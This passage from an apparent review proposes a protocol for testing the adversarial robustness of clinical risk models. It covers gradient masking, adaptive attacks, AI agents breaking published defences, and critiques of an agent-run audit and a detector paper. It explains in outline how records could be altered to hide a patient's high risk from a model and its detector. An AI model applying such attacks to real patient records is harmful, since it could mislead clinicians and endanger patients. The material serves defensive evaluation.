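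Gradient masking has three common causes. A step such as rounding may have no useful gradient, random changes to the input may give a different gradient on every run, or a long chain of calculations may shrink the gradient to almost nothing. Attackers can work around each of these. For example, PixelDefend rebuilds an image with a generative model before classifying it. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack and thought it impractical to calculate a gradient through the rebuilding step. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged, and accuracy fell to 9%. The same attack would be an obvious test for RADAR's repair step, which rebuilds health records in a similar way. RADAR's autoencoder is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker might be able to calculate its gradient directly.

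Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- An attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random search finds harmful changes that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

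Some researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case of masking, so a defence can pass all five checks and still be weak. Attacks on medical codes that don't use gradients can also fail. For example, greedy search fails when either of two codes is enough to raise the predicted risk.

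### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Hardly any developers of image defences ran such attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 of the newer defences from leading conferences and still broke all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended model.

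The developers had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own defence. Others attacked only part of the defence, or gave the attack a goal it could achieve without changing the prediction. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and they used only well-known tools.

One attack works against many detectors. The attacker picks a genuine input from another class, then alters the input under attack until the network's internal representations of the two match. In a hospital, this would mean altering a dying patient's record until the network represents it like the record of a real survivor. A detector that looks for unusual representations, such as the kernel density method that Watson and Al Moubayed used for comparison, would then find little unusual about the altered record.

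Tramèr and colleagues found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often made the model less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

### What image researchers use now

The usual test for image models is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three follow the gradient in different ways, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became popular because its settings are fixed and it checks automatically whether each attack has converged. Developers therefore can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

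The main public ranking of robust image models uses AutoAttack at a single budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) show that the ranking depends heavily on which budget is used. When they varied the budget under one measure of change, 17 defences for small colour photographs moved by at least five places. They recommend finding the smallest change to each input that causes a wrong prediction, which gives robust accuracy at every budget. They also note that existing benchmarks don't cover attacks that change only a few input values, the kind that matters most for medical codes.

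For tabular data, the closest equivalent is the combined gradient and genetic search by Simonetto and colleagues, which Djilani also used on tabular foundation models. The search does not account for a detector or cleaning step unless the tester adds that step to it.

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but language models have started to do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break 51 implementations of published image defences, given the paper and the code. In the later conference version, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. Much stronger agents are available now, so developers can no longer assume that an attacker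 lacks the skill to design an adaptive attack.

### An audit run by AI agents

In July 2026, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* tested whether agents can audit clinical models. Its author, Michael Eniolade, gave each agent a trained model, patient data and written instructions for four tests. The agent had to write the code and combine the results into a Security Posture Score from 0 to 100:

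$$\text{SPS}=100\,(0.35F+0.25M+0.20C+0.20B)$$

- F is 1 minus the fall in AUC after a one-step FGSM attack.
- M measures how well the model hides whether a particular patient was in its training data.
- C measures calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. It reaches zero when the average gap is about eight percentage points.
- B comes from moving 50 correctly classified records step by step towards the nearest record with the opposite outcome. It is the average number of steps before the prediction changes, divided by the maximum of 100.

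Eniolade used three models for breast cancer (569 tumour samples) and three for death in intensive care (MIMIC-IV). The table gives the reference results he used to mark the agents.

| Model | F | M | C | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, plain logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.8 |
| Breast cancer, calibrated random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.2 |
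| Breast cancer, adversarially trained XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.4 |
| Intensive care, plain logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.6 |
| Intensive care, calibrated random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.6 |
| Intensive care, adversarially trained XGBoost | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, and GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 54 runs cost about $47 in total. Agents can therefore carry out a prescribed audit cheaply, but this audit is not demanding.

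XGBoost has no useful gradient, so the agent fits a logistic regression to 30% of the training data and takes one step along that model's gradient. Eniolade acknowledges that XGBoost's perfect F could mean either that adversarial training worked or that the substitute model's gradient was no use for attacking XGBoost. The defended model's training data also included FGSM changes, the same kind of attack used in the test. Without an undefended XGBoost model for comparison, the defence's effect can't be separated from that of switching to XGBoost.

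The boundary test also looks unreliable. The breast cancer logistic regression has a B of 0.974, close to the maximum, even though its F of 0.004 means that the attack almost completely reversed its ranking of patients. The test moves each record towards one particular patient instead of searching for the nearest point where the prediction changes. The breast cancer measurements also keep their original units, so a step of the same size is tiny for the area of a cell nucleus and large for its smoothness.

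Combining the four parts into one score hides failures. In intensive care, the random forest was much more vulnerable to FGSM than the logistic regression, but its better calibration gave it a higher total. A model that gave every patient the average risk would score close to 100, because no attack could change its predictions and the score doesn't include accuracy on unaltered records. The audit study takes as given the weights and the threshold of 80 for recommending a model for use, which both come from Eniolade's own companion preprint.

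### A defence tested against an informed attacker

In *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*, Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested their defence against an attacker who knows about it. They trained language models to predict income from census records and death in hospital from MIMIC-IV records. The noise that differential privacy adds during training shifted the models' attention from entries such as diagnoses and laboratory values to entries such as ethnicity and insurance type, and models with larger shifts were easier to attack.

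The attack replaces these less relevant entries with plausible alternatives. The detector combines a signal for unusual internal representations with one for an unusual split of attention between important and less important entries. The informed attacker also tries to keep that split normal. The table gives the detector's AUC for telling altered records from genuine ones.

| Detector | Ordinary attack | Informed attack |
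|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Representation only | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Both, with attention read from a random layer | | 0.86 |

The figures for the ordinary attack match those for the census data, so the informed attack was probably not tested on patient records. That attack also targeted only half of the detector, since it didn't try to make the representation look normal. The result in the last row is even less certain, because an attacker could average over the layers, as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random changes to images, and Sardar and colleagues report no such attack.

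They argue that gradient masking is not a concern because their own attacks don't use the detector's gradient. But this doesn't show how well the detector would withstand an attack that did. In their results, PGD with full access to the model succeeded less often than random plausible substitutions, which may be a sign of gradient masking. The two attacks had different budgets, so the result doesn't prove it.

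The reported success rates are hard to interpret. On MIMIC-IV, the attack succeeded for 47% of patients who died and 19% of survivors. Since 11.5% of patients died, deaths should make up about 24% of the successes, but the paper reports 68%. The paper's formula also counts every record that the model misclassifies after the attack as a success, including records it had already misclassified. The model misclassified about 14% of patients before any attack, and the two success rates imply about 22% afterwards, so the attack may have added only about eight percentage points to the error rate.

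### State the threat model and the denominator

No one appears to have published a standard protocol for attacking models that use health records. The protocol proposed here adapts lessons from image research and from the clinical experiments above.

A test report should first state which entries the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and whether the aim is to make patients look sicker or healthier. A defence that stops people from hiding a high risk might not stop doctors from exaggerating one. Athalye and colleagues recommend assuming at least that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can query it, which is realistic for hospital staff or a supplier's employees. The main test should also give the attacker the model's parameters, because a defence that depends on keeping them secret fails once they leak.

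To simulate an attack, testers should alter the original record and then run the whole preprocessing pipeline on it, so that each false entry affects the model's inputs as it would in practice.

The same result can look mild or serious depending on the denominator. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test patients died, the model correctly predicted 70 of those deaths, and an attack made it miss 14 of the 70. Those 14 are 1.4% of all patients, 14% of all deaths and 20% of the deaths the model had correctly predicted.

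| Denominator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 1.4% |
| The 100 patients who died | 14% |
| The 70 deaths the model had predicted | 20% |

The last figure is the best measure of how well the attack works. Developers should report it with the number of deaths predicted before and after the attack (70 and 56), because an attacker can hide only a few deaths if the model predicts very few to begin with.

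### Attack at several strengths

Developers can test a defence with three kinds of attack. Random changes measure how unsystematic mistakes affect the model. A greedy search takes little compute and quickly exposes a fragile model. Only an adaptive attack can support a claim that the defence works against people who know about it. When only one or two codes change, developers can check every possible change and prove the result.

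The adaptive attack should target the complete system, including any detector or cleaning step. If the defence uses randomness, the attack should average over many runs. Testers should also try harmful records prepared on an undefended model, and start the search from several points. A record counts as broken if any attack flips its correct prediction. For example, suppose two attacks each flip 20 of 100 correct predictions, with five in common. Judged by either attack alone, 80 predictions seem safe, but the two attacks together flip 35, so at most 65 predictions are safe.

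Testers should repeat the attacks at several budgets, because the better of two models at one budget may be the worse at another. For codes, robust accuracy at a budget of k changes is

$$\rho(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[d_n>k]$$

Here dₙ is the smallest number of changes that makes the prediction for patient n wrong, or 0 if it is already wrong. The term in the sum is 1 if dₙ is greater than k and 0 otherwise. An attack may miss the smallest harmful change, so the measured curve is an upper limit on the model's true robustness. Here are two invented models:

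| Changes allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 82% | 70% | 35% | 10% |
| Model B | 84% | 79% | 72% | 55% | 30% |

Model A would appear more robust in a test that allowed one change, but model B would in a test that allowed five. The tests should also include one that allows a very large number of changes. If many predictions still stay the same, either the search is failing to find changes that would alter them or the model gives nearly everyone the same prediction.

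An undefended model of the same type should go through the same tests, so that any difference is due to the defence. Someone other than the developers should run the final attack, after the last change to the defence, because developers of the 13 image defences ran their own adaptive tests and missed weaknesses that outsiders found. Publishing working code makes outside tests possible. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers on image defences with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46.

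### Ask clinicians about the altered records

Clinicians should judge a sample of the successful attacks mixed with genuine records, without knowing which are which. At least two clinicians should judge each record independently, because they may disagree.

Clinicians first need to decide whether the altered record is plausible, because an attack that staff would notice is less dangerous than its success rate suggests. Statistical checks are a poor substitute for this judgement, since a common combination of entries can be obviously wrong for a particular patient and a rare one can be correct. Sardar and colleagues, for example, set their plausibility threshold so that 99% of genuine records would pass. The sample must also be large enough. If clinicians find nothing implausible in 100 altered records, the true share of implausible records could still be as high as 3%.

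The second question is whether the right prediction would change if the altered record accurately described another patient. It might if the alteration replaced type 2 diabetes with type 1, in which case the model may be right to change its prediction. Developers should report such cases separately. Checking the entry against another source would defend against them better than changing the model.

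### Test unaltered records, subgroups and a second hospital

A defence affects every patient, so developers should also report discrimination, calibration and false alarms on unaltered records. Discrimination, usually measured by AUC, shows how well the model still ranks patients by risk. Calibration needs a separate check because halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a patient with a 60% risk of death would then have a predicted risk of 30%. Developers should count false alarms at the threshold the hospital will use. Among 9,500 survivors, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8% means 285 more false alarms. If the defence includes a detector, developers should count its false alarms separately.

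Evaluators should break down all of these results, with and without an attack, by outcome, age, sex, ethnicity and length of history, because the average can look good even when the defence fails one group. Short histories may be especially easy to attack, since five changes affect a quarter of a record with 20 codes but only 3% of the average history in the MedAttacker experiment. Patients with rare diseases also need a separate check, because grouping codes or rebuilding records may remove the entries that distinguish them. Evaluators should report the number of patients in each group, as a few dozen can't support a firm conclusion.

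Finally, developers should repeat the tests at a second hospital. Balendran and colleagues treat resistance to attacks and performance on new populations as separate kinds of robustness, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The second hospital may code diagnoses differently, order tests less often or use another rule to fill in missing values. A detector that has learned the first hospital's recording patterns could flag many ordinary records at the second. The first round of tests should keep the original thresholds, to show what would happen if the hospital installed the system unchanged. A second round, with thresholds adjusted to local data, would show how much of any problem the hospital could fix without retraining the model.
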